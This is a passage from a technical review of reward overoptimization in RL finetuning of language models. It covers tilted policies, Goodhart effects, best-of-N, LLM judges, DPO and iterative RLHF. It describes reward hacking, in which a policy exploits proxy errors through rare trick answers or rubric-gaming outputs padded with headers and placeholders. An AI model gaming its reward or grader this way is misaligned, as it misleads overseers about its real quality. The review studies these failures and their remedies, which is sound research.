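where Λ is the average variance of the data. When generation has gone a fraction t of the way from noise to data, their equations give a variance of (1 − t)^(2(1 − b)) in the uncovered directions. For Λ = 0.1 and t = 0.98, this is 0.0017, when it should be about 0.1. Near the end of generation, the input is almost clean and the best estimate is close to x itself, which requires b ≈ 1. The trained value is much lower because it suits inputs that are half noise.

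The cause is therefore a mismatch between the architecture and the data, and Cui and colleagues suggest fixing b at a larger value instead of training it. Training a new model on the first one's samples makes the problem worse. In their example, the second model's samples varied even less and had lost all meaningful structure. They call the loss of variance mode collapse, but it differs from dropping whole groups of outputs, since every cluster may survive in a narrower form.

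Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, studied the loss of whole clusters in linear models that could represent their targets exactly. When the models learned from examples, they eventually found every cluster, but the time needed to find each one was inversely proportional to its share of the data. A cluster with a 1% share took about 90 times as long as one with a 90% share, so a model could miss it if training stopped too early.

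When the models instead minimized the reverse KL to the target, some runs permanently merged two clusters, even though all clusters had equal weight. This matters for RL finetuning because maximizing a KL-penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to the tilted policy. A model may therefore collapse even if the tilted policy is diverse and the model could represent it. GX-Chen and colleagues did not see this problem in their simulations, which gave every output its own adjustable score. In a neural network, outputs share weights, and nothing guarantees that training will reach the optimum.

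## When does optimizing a flawed reward make the true reward fall?

The tilted policy is the best policy for the score in its formula, even if that score is a poor measure of what people want. If a developer lowers β while keeping an imperfect proxy reward unchanged, the policy's average proxy reward can only rise. The true reward may rise too, level off, or peak and then fall, depending on where the proxy makes its mistakes.

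### A flawed reward that never does harm

Suppose that, under the reference policy, the true and proxy rewards of an answer are jointly Gaussian with standard deviations σ and σ_p and correlation ρ. Multiplying this density by exp(proxy/β) and renormalizing raises the mean proxy reward by σ_p²/β and leaves its standard deviation unchanged. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then σ_p²/(2β²), so the mean proxy reward rises by σ_p · √(2 · KL).

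Tilting doesn't distinguish between answers with the same proxy score, so the average true reward at each score stays what it was. For jointly Gaussian rewards, a plot of this average against the proxy score is a straight line with slope ρσ/σ_p. Multiplying the slope by the proxy gain yields

true gain = ρσ · √(2 · KL).

With ρ = 0.5, standard deviations of 1 and β = 0.25, the KL divergence is 8, the proxy reward rises by 4 and the true reward rises by 2. Halving β doubles both gains. A perfect proxy would have raised the true reward by 4 at the same divergence, so the flaw halves the gain in true reward. As long as ρ is positive, the true reward rises without limit as β shrinks.

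*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) instead measures the waste by how far the final policy is from the one the true reward would have produced. In the Gaussian case, tilting with the proxy leaves a fraction 1 − R² of the original KL divergence, where R² is the fraction of the true reward's variance that the proxy explains. At ρ = 0.5, with the proxy scaled to best predict the true reward, 75% of the divergence remains.

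### Errors in rare answers

For any rewards, differentiating the tilted policy's average gives

d(true reward)/d(1/β) = covariance of true and proxy reward under the tilted policy.

In the Gaussian case, tilting changes the averages but not the covariance, so the true reward keeps rising. In general the covariance changes too, because the tilted policy gives more and more weight to answers that used to be rare, and the proxy may be wrong about those.

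Three kinds of answer are enough to show this. Under the reference policy, 1% of answers are good, with a true and proxy reward of 1. One in 100,000 is a trick answer, with a true reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 1.5. The rest are useless, and both their rewards are 0. A policy's average true reward is therefore the share of its answers that are good.

| β | Good answers | Tricks | Proxy reward |
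|---|---|---|---|
| No tilting | 1% | 0.001% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.7% | 0.61 |
| 0.12 | 92% | 6% | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 1.06 |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 1.48 |

The true reward rises to a smooth peak near β = 0.12 and then collapses, with no sharp transition. This happens even though the true and flawed rewards have a correlation of 0.999 under the reference policy, far higher than in the Gaussian example, where the true reward never falls. A high correlation doesn't rule out a collapse because it mostly reflects common answers, and strong optimization depends on the rare ones with the highest scores.

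*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models such cases with a proxy equal to α times the true quality plus (1 − α) times a spurious feature. Tilting then multiplies the weight of each quality level by an extra factor that depends on how the spurious feature varies among answers of that quality. As β shrinks, this factor can dominate the selection.

Correlation does guarantee something for small changes. A theorem in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a lower bound on the true gain, measured in standard deviations:

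true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

Here χ² is the average, under the reference policy, of (π/π_ref − 1)², so it grows quickly when rare answers become common. For a Gaussian proxy with ρ = 0.5, the bound is positive only up to a KL divergence of about 0.28. The Gaussian true reward keeps rising beyond that because of the shape of its distribution, which the correlation alone does not guarantee. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that in the extreme case, where the reference policy never gives a particular answer, the correlation places no constraint on that answer's true reward.

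### A judge with the wrong target

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, solved a teacher-student model in which an imperfect judge selects among samples at inference time. This involves no further training, but it is closely related to RL finetuning.

The teacher is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The student learns by Bayesian linear regression, so for a new input it has a Gaussian distribution of possible answers, with a mean and a standard deviation s. It draws k answers, and a judge with its own weights scores each answer y by

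score = −(y − judge's target)².

The student then picks one of the k answers with probability proportional to exp(score/β). As β goes to zero, this becomes best-of-k, which always picks the highest-scoring answer. With unlimited samples, this sampling rule reproduces the tilted policy. The true reward is minus the squared distance from the teacher's noise-free answer, so it falls as this error rises.

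If the judge is the teacher itself, best-of-k has an error of approximately

(πs²/k²) · exp(Δ²/s²)

for large k, where Δ is the distance from the student's mean to the correct answer. The closest of k samples lies at a distance proportional to 1/k, and squaring this gives the 1/k² law. Doubling the number of samples cuts the error to a quarter. The exponential factor is the price of a poor student. If its mean is three standard deviations off, the factor is about 8,100, so the student needs 90 times as many samples for the same error.

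Now suppose that the student's mean is correct but the judge's target is a distance b away from it. Extending the same calculation to this case gives, for large k,

error ≈ b² + (1 − 2b²/s²) · (πs²/k²) · exp(b²/s²).

If b is less than about 0.71s, the second term is positive and shrinks, so more samples keep reducing the error. If b is larger, the error approaches b² from below, so it is lower at some finite k than in the limit. For b = s = 1, the error is 1 with one sample, 0.77 with two, 0.79 with three and 0.83 with four, then climbs back towards 1. If the judge is off by two standard deviations (b = 2, s = 1), the error climbs towards 4, four times the error without selection.

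Halder and Pehlevan themselves give a condition for soft selection, from a series expansion that holds when β is much larger than s². In the same example with a correct mean, more samples always help if β is at least

β\* = 6(s² + b²).

When β is below β\*, the best number of samples, k, is about (4/3) · β\*/(β\* − β). For s = 1, b = 3 and β = 40, this gives k = 4. Selection at such a high β is so weak that the error falls only from 1 to 0.97, and unlimited samples do almost as well. The choice of k matters much more when selection is strict.

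The best judge sometimes differs from the teacher. Soft selection moves the answer only part of the way to the judge's target, so if the student's mean is too low, a judge whose target is somewhat too high gives a lower error than one identical to the teacher.

To test the model, Halder and Pehlevan sampled answers to school mathematics problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With a weak judge, accuracy peaked at a finite number of samples and at an intermediate β. With a nearly ideal judge that checked every step, the error fell as a power of k, but the exponent differed from the predicted 2. They attribute the difference to how often a model's answers come close to the correct one, and regard the agreement as only qualitative.

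### Can the true reward turn more than once?

A developer who sees the true reward fall would want to know whether it might recover under stronger optimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger. This would leave four possibilities: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, or a fall followed by a rise.

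They first replace each proxy score by its percentile u among the reference policy's answers, so u is uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-n then selects percentile u with density n · uⁿ⁻¹, which shifts towards 1 as n grows. The theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward and families of policies that shift steadily towards higher scores in this way, including the tilted policy.

That last condition is too weak. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere. Under best-of-n it averages

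0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 near n = 45 and recovers to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n and the tilted policy if the average true reward, plotted against the proxy percentile, itself turns at most once. This is plausible for a proxy that is sound up to some score and misleading above it, but a developer can't take it for granted.

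In that common case, the location of the peak depends on how rare the misleading scores are. Suppose the true reward equals the percentile, except in the top share c of answers, where it is zero. Best-of-n then averages

n/(n + 1) · (1 − c)ⁿ⁺¹,

which peaks near n = 1/√c. If the top 1% of answers are worthless, the best choice is about 10 samples, which gives a true reward of 0.81, compared with 0.49 for one sample and 0.36 for 100.

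For the tilted policy, the true reward peaks where its covariance with the proxy reward reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues use such conditions in an algorithm for choosing n or β. The algorithm requires true-reward scores for a sample of answers, so it helps only if a developer can accurately score some answers but not all of them.

The sampling results are also relevant to RL finetuning. If the number of samples is one plus a Poisson draw, the resulting policy nearly matches the tilted policy. When proxy scores are uniform and the two policies have equal average reward, their KL divergences from the reference policy differ by at most 0.007.

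### Heavy-tailed errors

Large errors can also make the KL penalty ineffective. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and examine how often the error is very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose this probability is 1/t³ for the proxy reward. A policy can take the answers that score above t and raise their total probability to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is roughly

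(10/t) · log(10t²).

For t = 1,000,000, the policy changes one answer in 100,000 and has a divergence of 0.0003. With a large enough t, the policy can have an arbitrarily large proxy gain and an arbitrarily small divergence. The true reward hardly changes, because nearly all the answers stay the same. If the probability fell exponentially, as exp(−t), the same change would have a divergence of about 10 at any large t.

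For a heavy-tailed proxy, the sum Z in the tilted policy is infinite at every β, so the KL-penalized objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policies have an enormous proxy reward and tiny KL divergence but no gain in true reward. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They did not prove that training would find these policies.

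Errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true reward are harmless by comparison. The factor exp(proxy/β) splits into exp(true/β) times exp(error/β), so the tilted policy's distribution of true reward is the same as if there were no error at all. The error only increases the KL divergence. (The tails must be thinner than any exponential, or Z still becomes infinite at small β.)

Even unbiased errors in the proxy can limit how far optimization raises the true reward, as another example from Kwa and colleagues shows. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for mediocre answers, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it has unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with lucky errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the true reward tends to 0 as selection becomes stricter, but the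 limit is 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre answers. If the errors were independent of the true reward, the true reward would grow without limit.

They found no clear sign of heavy tails in two reward models, one based on Pythia-1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Scores of 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed, though random strings of tokens gave ambiguous results for Starling. They also searched for high-scoring strings, but using the best one in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13. If errors in real reward models are light-tailed, a falling true reward must come from dependence between the error and the true reward, as in the example with the tricks.

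### Coverage and the number of samples

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived guarantees that need no particular distribution of rewards. (Huang, Xu and Li, who studied mode collapse, are a different group.) They compare best-of-N with any better policy π\* that one might hope to match, and define its coverage as

C = average of π\*(y)/π_ref(y) over answers y from π\*.

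A low C is good, despite the name. If the reference policy is correct 10% of the time, and π\* gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy, then C is 10.

Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy. Up to constants and logarithms, and for rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of π\* by at most

C/N + √(N · ε²).

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough answer. The second term arises because selection may pick the answer with the largest error. The largest of N squared errors is at most their sum, which averages N · ε². For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms are about 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the second term is 1, so the guarantee is worthless.

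The best N grows as (C/ε)^(2/3). Huang, Block and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N loses about √(N · ε²), so a better proof could not remove the growing term. These are worst cases, but in the Gaussian example more samples always help, even though the proxy has a large mean squared error.

They propose replacing the KL penalty by one based on χ². The optimal policy is then

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (proxy(y) − λ)/β),

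where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's probability now rises in proportion to its score instead of exponentially, so a very rare answer needs an extremely small β to become common. In the example with the tricks, this policy gives more than 99.8% good answers at β = 0.01, while the KL-penalized policy never exceeds 92%. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that their sampling version comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee that any method can have, provided that β suits the proxy's error and the coverage.

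They tested both methods on school mathematics problems, using answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single sample, with uncertainties of about one point.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best of 8,192 | χ² method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
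| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Heavy selection was harmful only with the weakest reward model. The χ² method helped with the two weaker reward models, but it had an advantage because β was tuned while N was fixed.

### The rise and fall in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment on this question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the true reward, trained smaller proxies on its judgements, and optimized language models against the proxies. The true reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL, their fitted curves were d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n and d · (a − b · log d) for RL, where a and b depend on the proxy. The a · d term has the same form as the Gaussian result, and the b term bends the curve downwards. Kwa and colleagues attribute the bend to dependence between the error and the true reward.

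Khalaf and colleagues used a similar design, with 44-million-parameter proxies and a reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. In others, selecting by the proxy lowered the true reward at every number of samples, so it was best not to select.

More recent RL runs show the same pattern with a different kind of proxy. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to answer medical questions. For each question, a cheap language model checked the answer against a list of criteria (a rubric), and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one from another company both graded the model's answers to 1,000 questions from a separate medical benchmark.

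At first, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In a second run, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%. The late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria such as "well-organized" but add little content. The training judge also erred mostly in one direction, often accepting criteria that the stronger judge rejected but rarely rejecting ones it accepted.

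The stronger judge is itself a proxy. Yang and colleagues correctly argue that a constant bias would shift the judge's curve without bending it downwards, but the judge's errors could change as the answers change. Each condition was run only once. The test questions also came from a different source than the training questions, so part of the decline may reflect worse transfer between datasets. Still, smaller models with 4 and 1.7 billion parameters declined in the same way.

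The runs are consistent with a proxy that is accurate for ordinary answers but misleading for a rare type that optimization makes common. They can't test the formulas more closely, because the curves are plotted against training steps instead of KL divergence, and a network doesn't necessarily pass through the tilted policies during training.

Yang and colleagues also tried scoring answers on a random half of the criteria, drawn anew for each question at each step, so that no single trick always worked. The stronger judge's score peaked at about the same level but fell less afterward. Between steps 400 and 600, its average was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medicine and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on science.

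## How much optimization can a reward model learned from limited data bear?

The theory so far takes the proxy reward's errors as given. In practice, they depend on how many comparisons the reward model learned from and which answers those comparisons included. Most of the theory below therefore includes human preferences, in a stylized form called the Bradley–Terry model, where the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference between their true rewards.

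### Errors where comparisons are scarce

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of d features of the answer, r(y) = θ · φ(y). The log-odds that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ are then θ · (φ(y₁) − φ(y₂)), so fitting θ to M comparisons is logistic regression on the differences between features. A comparison of two answers that share a feature reveals nothing about that feature's weight. If the features vary independently among the reference policy's answers, with variance s_k for feature k, and the compared answers are close in quality, standard theory gives for M much larger than d

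typical error in θ_k ≈ √(2/(M · s_k)).

With M = 10,000 comparisons, the error in a feature's weight is 0.014 if the feature has variance 1 and 1.4 if it has variance 0.0001. On the reference policy's answers, each feature still adds about 2/M to the mean squared error of the scores, because the feature with the larger error hardly varies. A test on such answers therefore cannot show which weights are badly wrong.

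Optimization can expose a reward model's errors on rare features. A stock phrase might appear in one of 10,000 answers and have no effect on quality. If it turns up in two comparisons, there is a one in four chance that the answer containing it won both. The best-fitting weight is then infinite, since every increase makes the data more probable. Regularization keeps the weight finite, but even a weight of 2 makes the tilted policy at β = 0.2 use the phrase in 69% of its answers. Underrating the phrase doesn't offset this, because it only removes a phrase that was already rare.

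Low variance alone is not the problem. If the features are Gaussian, tilting moves the policy along each of them in proportion to its variance, and errors in the weights only waste KL divergence. The true gain is then roughly ρσ · √(2 · KL), as for the Gaussian proxy earlier, with

ρ = σ/√(σ² + 2d/M),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. For σ = 0.5 and 100 features, ρ is about 0.85 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.96 with 10,000. The dangerous features are instead those that are rare but large when present.

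Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the best-fitting linear reward can fail where one trained pessimistically succeeds, according to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). Pessimistic training lowers an answer's score when the data leave that score uncertain.

A limited number of prompts does less harm than noisy comparisons, at least in the linear case. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume that training has access to the true rewards. They prove that if the prompts cover every feature, RL recovers the true weights exactly from finitely many prompts, with high probability. Under a weaker coverage condition, they prove only that the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of prompts.

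### The KL budget that comparisons support

How far should a developer let the policy drift, given M comparisons? Aouad and colleagues study this in a very simple setting. There is a large collection of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. Someone chooses M pairs to compare without knowing the prompt or the rewards, and the reference policy picks among relevant answers regardless of quality. For every policy with a KL divergence of at most K, they prove

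true gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K is the same as in the Gaussian calculation. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Picking any other answer is a blind choice with no expected gain, and the best of m normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log m).

They also prove that a well-chosen dataset can get fairly close to the upper bound. If the comparisons cover every pair among about √(2M) answers, they reveal the ranking of those answers, and the gain is at least about σ · √(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when both terms in the minimum are large. This also holds for noisy Bradley–Terry labels. As M grows, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound approaches √2.

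The recommended budget is therefore K ≈ log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 to it. For p = 0.1, increasing M from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the upper bound on the gain from 3.9σ to 4.5σ.

The predicted curve of true reward rises like √K and then levels off. The formula has a kink where the two limits meet, but these are bounds, so the actual curve may bend smoothly. The predicted curve doesn't fall, because the proxy in the proof is the expected true reward given the comparisons. The average proxy and true rewards are therefore equal for any policy, and one cannot rise while the other falls. Reward overfitting requires a reward model that is more confident than its data justify, like the one that overrated the stock phrase. Optimizing beyond the budget doesn't help further, but the theorem does not show that it does harm.

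The logarithm comes from assuming that rewards are independent, so that comparing two answers gives no information about a third. In the linear Gaussian model, every comparison helps to score every answer, and the true reward keeps growing with √K for any M well above d. The amount of optimization a dataset can support therefore depends mostly on how well the reward model generalizes to answers nobody compared. The theory summarizes this generalization with a single number, p.

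To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the raters. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and one in log M explained 99.0%, compared with 80% for √M. With noisy labels, log M fitted that proxy slightly better. √(log M) fitted the two larger proxies better, and the differences were statistically significant for noise-free labels. The experiments clearly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth but hardly settle its exact form. The fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they don't test the budget rule.

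### An exact formula for the cost of a flawed proxy

Bounds are unnecessary if we know the rewards and assume that training reaches the tilted policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive exact results for this case. The first follows from the identity r(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Averaging it over the tilted policy and over the reference policy, then subtracting, gives

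reward gain = β · [KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_β)].

The second compares the policy tilted by the true reward with the one tilted by the proxy, at the same β. Write e(y) for the proxy's error, proxy minus true reward. Their formula can be rearranged to

loss of true reward = −Cov(true reward, exp(e/β)) / average of exp(e/β),

where the covariance and the average are over answers from the policy tilted by the true reward. An error that is independent of the true reward among those answers costs nothing. An error that favours worse answers is costly, and a smaller β magnifies it. If the proxy merely exaggerates real differences, the loss is negative, because the proxy then acts like the true reward with a smaller β and moves the policy further.

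The factor exp(e/β) grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss itself as growing this way, but it cannot exceed the range of the true reward. In the earlier example with rare trick answers, the loss is 0.4 percentage points at β = 0.2, 6 at 0.12, 13 at 0.1 and 96 at 0.05, and it can hardly grow further. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also combine their formula with the claim that the true reward must eventually decline, which the Gaussian example contradicts.

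Both results can be computed from samples of the reference policy, so a developer with trusted scores for those samples could compare several reward models before any training. About a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough in tests, though small values of β needed more. The same calculation gives the highest reward possible at each KL divergence. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-N came close to this limit, while the best runs of PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it.

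### What averaging reward models can repair

A common defence against reward overfitting is to average the scores of several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if n reward models are drawn independently from the same distribution, such as by repeated training runs, optimizing their average achieves a true reward that approaches what an infinite ensemble would achieve, with an error of order 1/√n. This limit matches the result of optimizing the true reward itself if the models are right on average, but averaging does not remove a mistake they all share.

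For rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the constant in this bound can be as large as 10 · e²⁰, or about five billion.

The benefit of an ensemble also depends more on what its members share than on how many there are. In the linear model, logistic regression has a single best fit, so repeated runs on the same comparisons give identical reward models and averaging changes nothing. Splitting the data equally among n members doesn't help either, because each member's error variance is then n times as large and averaging only restores the original value. Averaging removes error caused by randomness in training but not error caused by limited data. Disagreement between members trained on different data is more useful, because it is largest where comparisons are scarce. Scoring each answer by its lowest score in the ensemble uses that disagreement to make the reward estimate more pessimistic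 where members disagree more.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It inserts the tilted policy's identity for r(y) into the Bradley–Terry formula. The term β log Z is the same for both answers and cancels, which leaves the loss

log(1 + exp(−βΔ)), with Δ = log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)),

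where y₁ is the answer the rater preferred. If the policy is flexible enough, the result is the tilted policy for the best-fitting reward, so DPO inherits that reward's errors. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, make this point about both methods, which treat an uncertain estimate as if it were exact.

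Some of the errors follow from the loss depending only on probability ratios. The preferred answer can lose probability as long as the other loses more, and an answer that appears in no comparison can end up with any probability. If one answer wins every recorded comparison with another, the loss keeps falling as the loser's probability goes to zero, whatever β is. The penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference then has no effect on this pair.

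The proved results on DPO's over-optimization are bounds that depend on which policies the data cover. DPO's guarantee requires data that cover every policy the model could represent, since any of them might look good by mistake. *χPO*, a variant from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), needs data that cover only the policy it is supposed to match. *SquareχPO* (2025) traces the difference to one extra term: χPO adds the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) to the logarithm of that ratio, which DPO uses alone. To make an answer 1,000 times as likely as under π_ref, DPO needs evidence for a reward increase of only 6.9β, which a few lucky comparisons can supply, while χPO needs evidence for an increase of about 1,006β, which they cannot.

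Adding an SFT loss to DPO is a simpler remedy with a weaker guarantee. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* constructs cases in which this remedy fails if β is below 1/(2 log n), where n is the number of comparisons. Since a large β also lowers reward, the shortfall in reward may shrink only as 1/log n. χPO assumes that the compared answers came from the reference policy, which is false when a developer uses comparisons of answers from another company's model. Barla and colleagues avoid this assumption by training several DPO policies on separate parts of the data and favouring answers that all of them give a reasonably high probability. Their guarantee covers only finite lists of prompts and answers, where each answer to each prompt has its own adjustable probability.

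More data cannot remove the error that arises when no set of scores can reproduce the raters' preferences. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time (log-odds of 1 each). Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds add to 2, so raters must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the average violation of this rule over triples of answers. They prove an upper bound on DPO's excess loss that includes the violation and, for bounded preferences, a lower bound proportional to it. A larger network reduces other parts of the error but not this one. These bounds apply to how well DPO predicts preferences and do not determine the true reward of the answers it generates.

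Nobody seems to have published an exact high-dimensional learning curve for DPO, but one could be assembled for the simplest case. If the policy is π_ref(y) · exp(w · φ(y)), renormalized, DPO is logistic regression with weights βw, for which exact high-dimensional formulas exist. With Gaussian features of equal variance, the gain in true reward is σ · overlap · √(2 · KL), where "overlap" is the overlap between the learned and true weights.

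This case has a sharp transition. Below a certain number of comparisons per feature, some weight vector predicts every recorded preference correctly, so the loss has no minimum and longer training keeps moving the policy further from the reference, at any β. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that the threshold is two comparisons per feature when the labels are coin flips. Real preferences raise it because they are easier to fit. But the true reward would not decrease on either side of the threshold, as long as the overlap is positive. To explain the rise and fall that Rafailov and colleagues found for DPO-like methods in 2024, the model would need a less convenient distribution of answers.

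### When the policy produces the reward model's data

If errors are largest where comparisons are scarce, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of the optimized policy's answers. In iterative RLHF, developers collect these comparisons, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four such rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true preferences. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but did not vanish, and the gains mostly faded after the third round. The true reward collapsed at KL divergences above about 200 in the first round but stayed positive there in the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from the SFT model each time gave the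 best results. Policies that continued from the previous round usually failed to recover once they had overfitted.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. (Springer, Lee and colleagues use "alignment collapse" for a different effect, the loss of safety after harmless finetuning.) Its clearest result is the exact solution of a small model. An answer is a vector y, and its true reward follows a bell curve that peaks at y\*. The reward model is linear, w · y. In each round the policy gives the single answer that maximizes w · y − β|y|²/2, which is y = w/β. The reward model then takes a gradient step to reduce its squared error on that answer.

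That step changes w only along y, the direction w already has, so the weights can grow or shrink but the policy stays on the line through its first answer. Without weight decay, it stops where the proxy reward equals the true reward for the only answer the reward model is given. With the settings of the paper's simulation and an overlap of 0.8 between the initial weights and y\*, the true reward ends at 2.4, whereas the best point on the line would give 2.7 and y\* would give 10. The theorem assumes small steps and a starting length below that of the final answer.

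The proposed remedy is a policy that anticipates retraining. Gauthier and colleagues show that its gradient is the ordinary one plus a steering term, which measures how giving an answer would change the reward model's later scores. For a squared error, their simplified version adds to each answer's reward an amount proportional to

−(proxy reward − true reward) · |gradient of the proxy with respect to its weights|².

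Overrated answers therefore lose reward and underrated ones gain it. The benefit of anticipating retraining is clear when the reward model is fit by unregularized least squares with a constant term. After retraining, the model's average error on the policy's own answers is zero, so a policy that maximizes its score after retraining also maximizes the average true reward. But if raters make systematic mistakes, the same policy would maximize their mistaken approval instead.

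The correction also requires the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. A practical version estimates it from how the reward model's scores changed in the last update. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B on 817 questions about common misconceptions, the version with access to the true preferences beat standard training in 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. The practical version won 55%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties in a single training run. This is thin evidence, and the training signal was another model's likelihood, not truthfulness.

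The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they retrained under different conditions. The solved model has one answer per round, no memory of earlier rounds and a reward model too simple to represent the true reward. In a neural-network version, Gauthier and colleagues found that standard training failed when the reward model had two layers of 32 units and learned from the latest 50 samples. Either widening the layers to 256 units or keeping all past data largely removed the collapse, but raising the number of stored samples to 500 did not reliably help. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results with pooled data, and with thousands of varied answers per round. Their reward models were far smaller than the one they imitated, so limited size alone does not cause a collapse. Retraining helps when new comparisons widen the range of answers the reward model has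 learned from. It can fail when new comparisons replace the old ones and the policy's answers have become too similar to reveal the reward model's remaining errors.

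## Do language models show sharp transitions during finetuning?

Some solvable models contain true jumps. The RL perceptron, for example, gets trapped when the penalty strength exceeds a threshold. Researchers also report "phase transitions" in language models, but often use the term loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, applies it to any qualitative shift in behaviour, continuous or not. Showing a sharp transition in the strict sense requires stronger evidence, because a finite model can only approximate a jump.

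### Telling a jump from a steep slope

The most direct evidence of a sharp transition would be a change that happens over a narrower range in larger models. *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) applies this test to networks that lose accuracy as noise increases, and finds that the drop narrows as the networks grow. If the width shrinks as one over the square root of model size, the change in a model 100 times as large takes up a tenth of the range. The test is harder to apply to finetuning because the amount of data has to grow with the model. In the solvable models, the right amount is a fixed number of examples per dimension, but nobody knows the equivalent for language models.

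A jump should also recur when researchers repeat the training with other random seeds, though not always in the same place. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the top layers of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained it 80 times on each of several mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions. (This Zhao did not write *From Approximation to Emergence*.) With 5% questions in the mixture, most runs scored near zero because the model did not answer in the required format. With more than 20%, every run did about as well as guessing or better. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters in loss as well as accuracy.

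A single run can therefore jump while the share of successful runs rises gradually. Small perceptrons behave similarly near their threshold. But finding two clusters of runs at one model size doesn't show that the transition from failure to success narrows as models grow.

### Harsh metrics can imitate a jump

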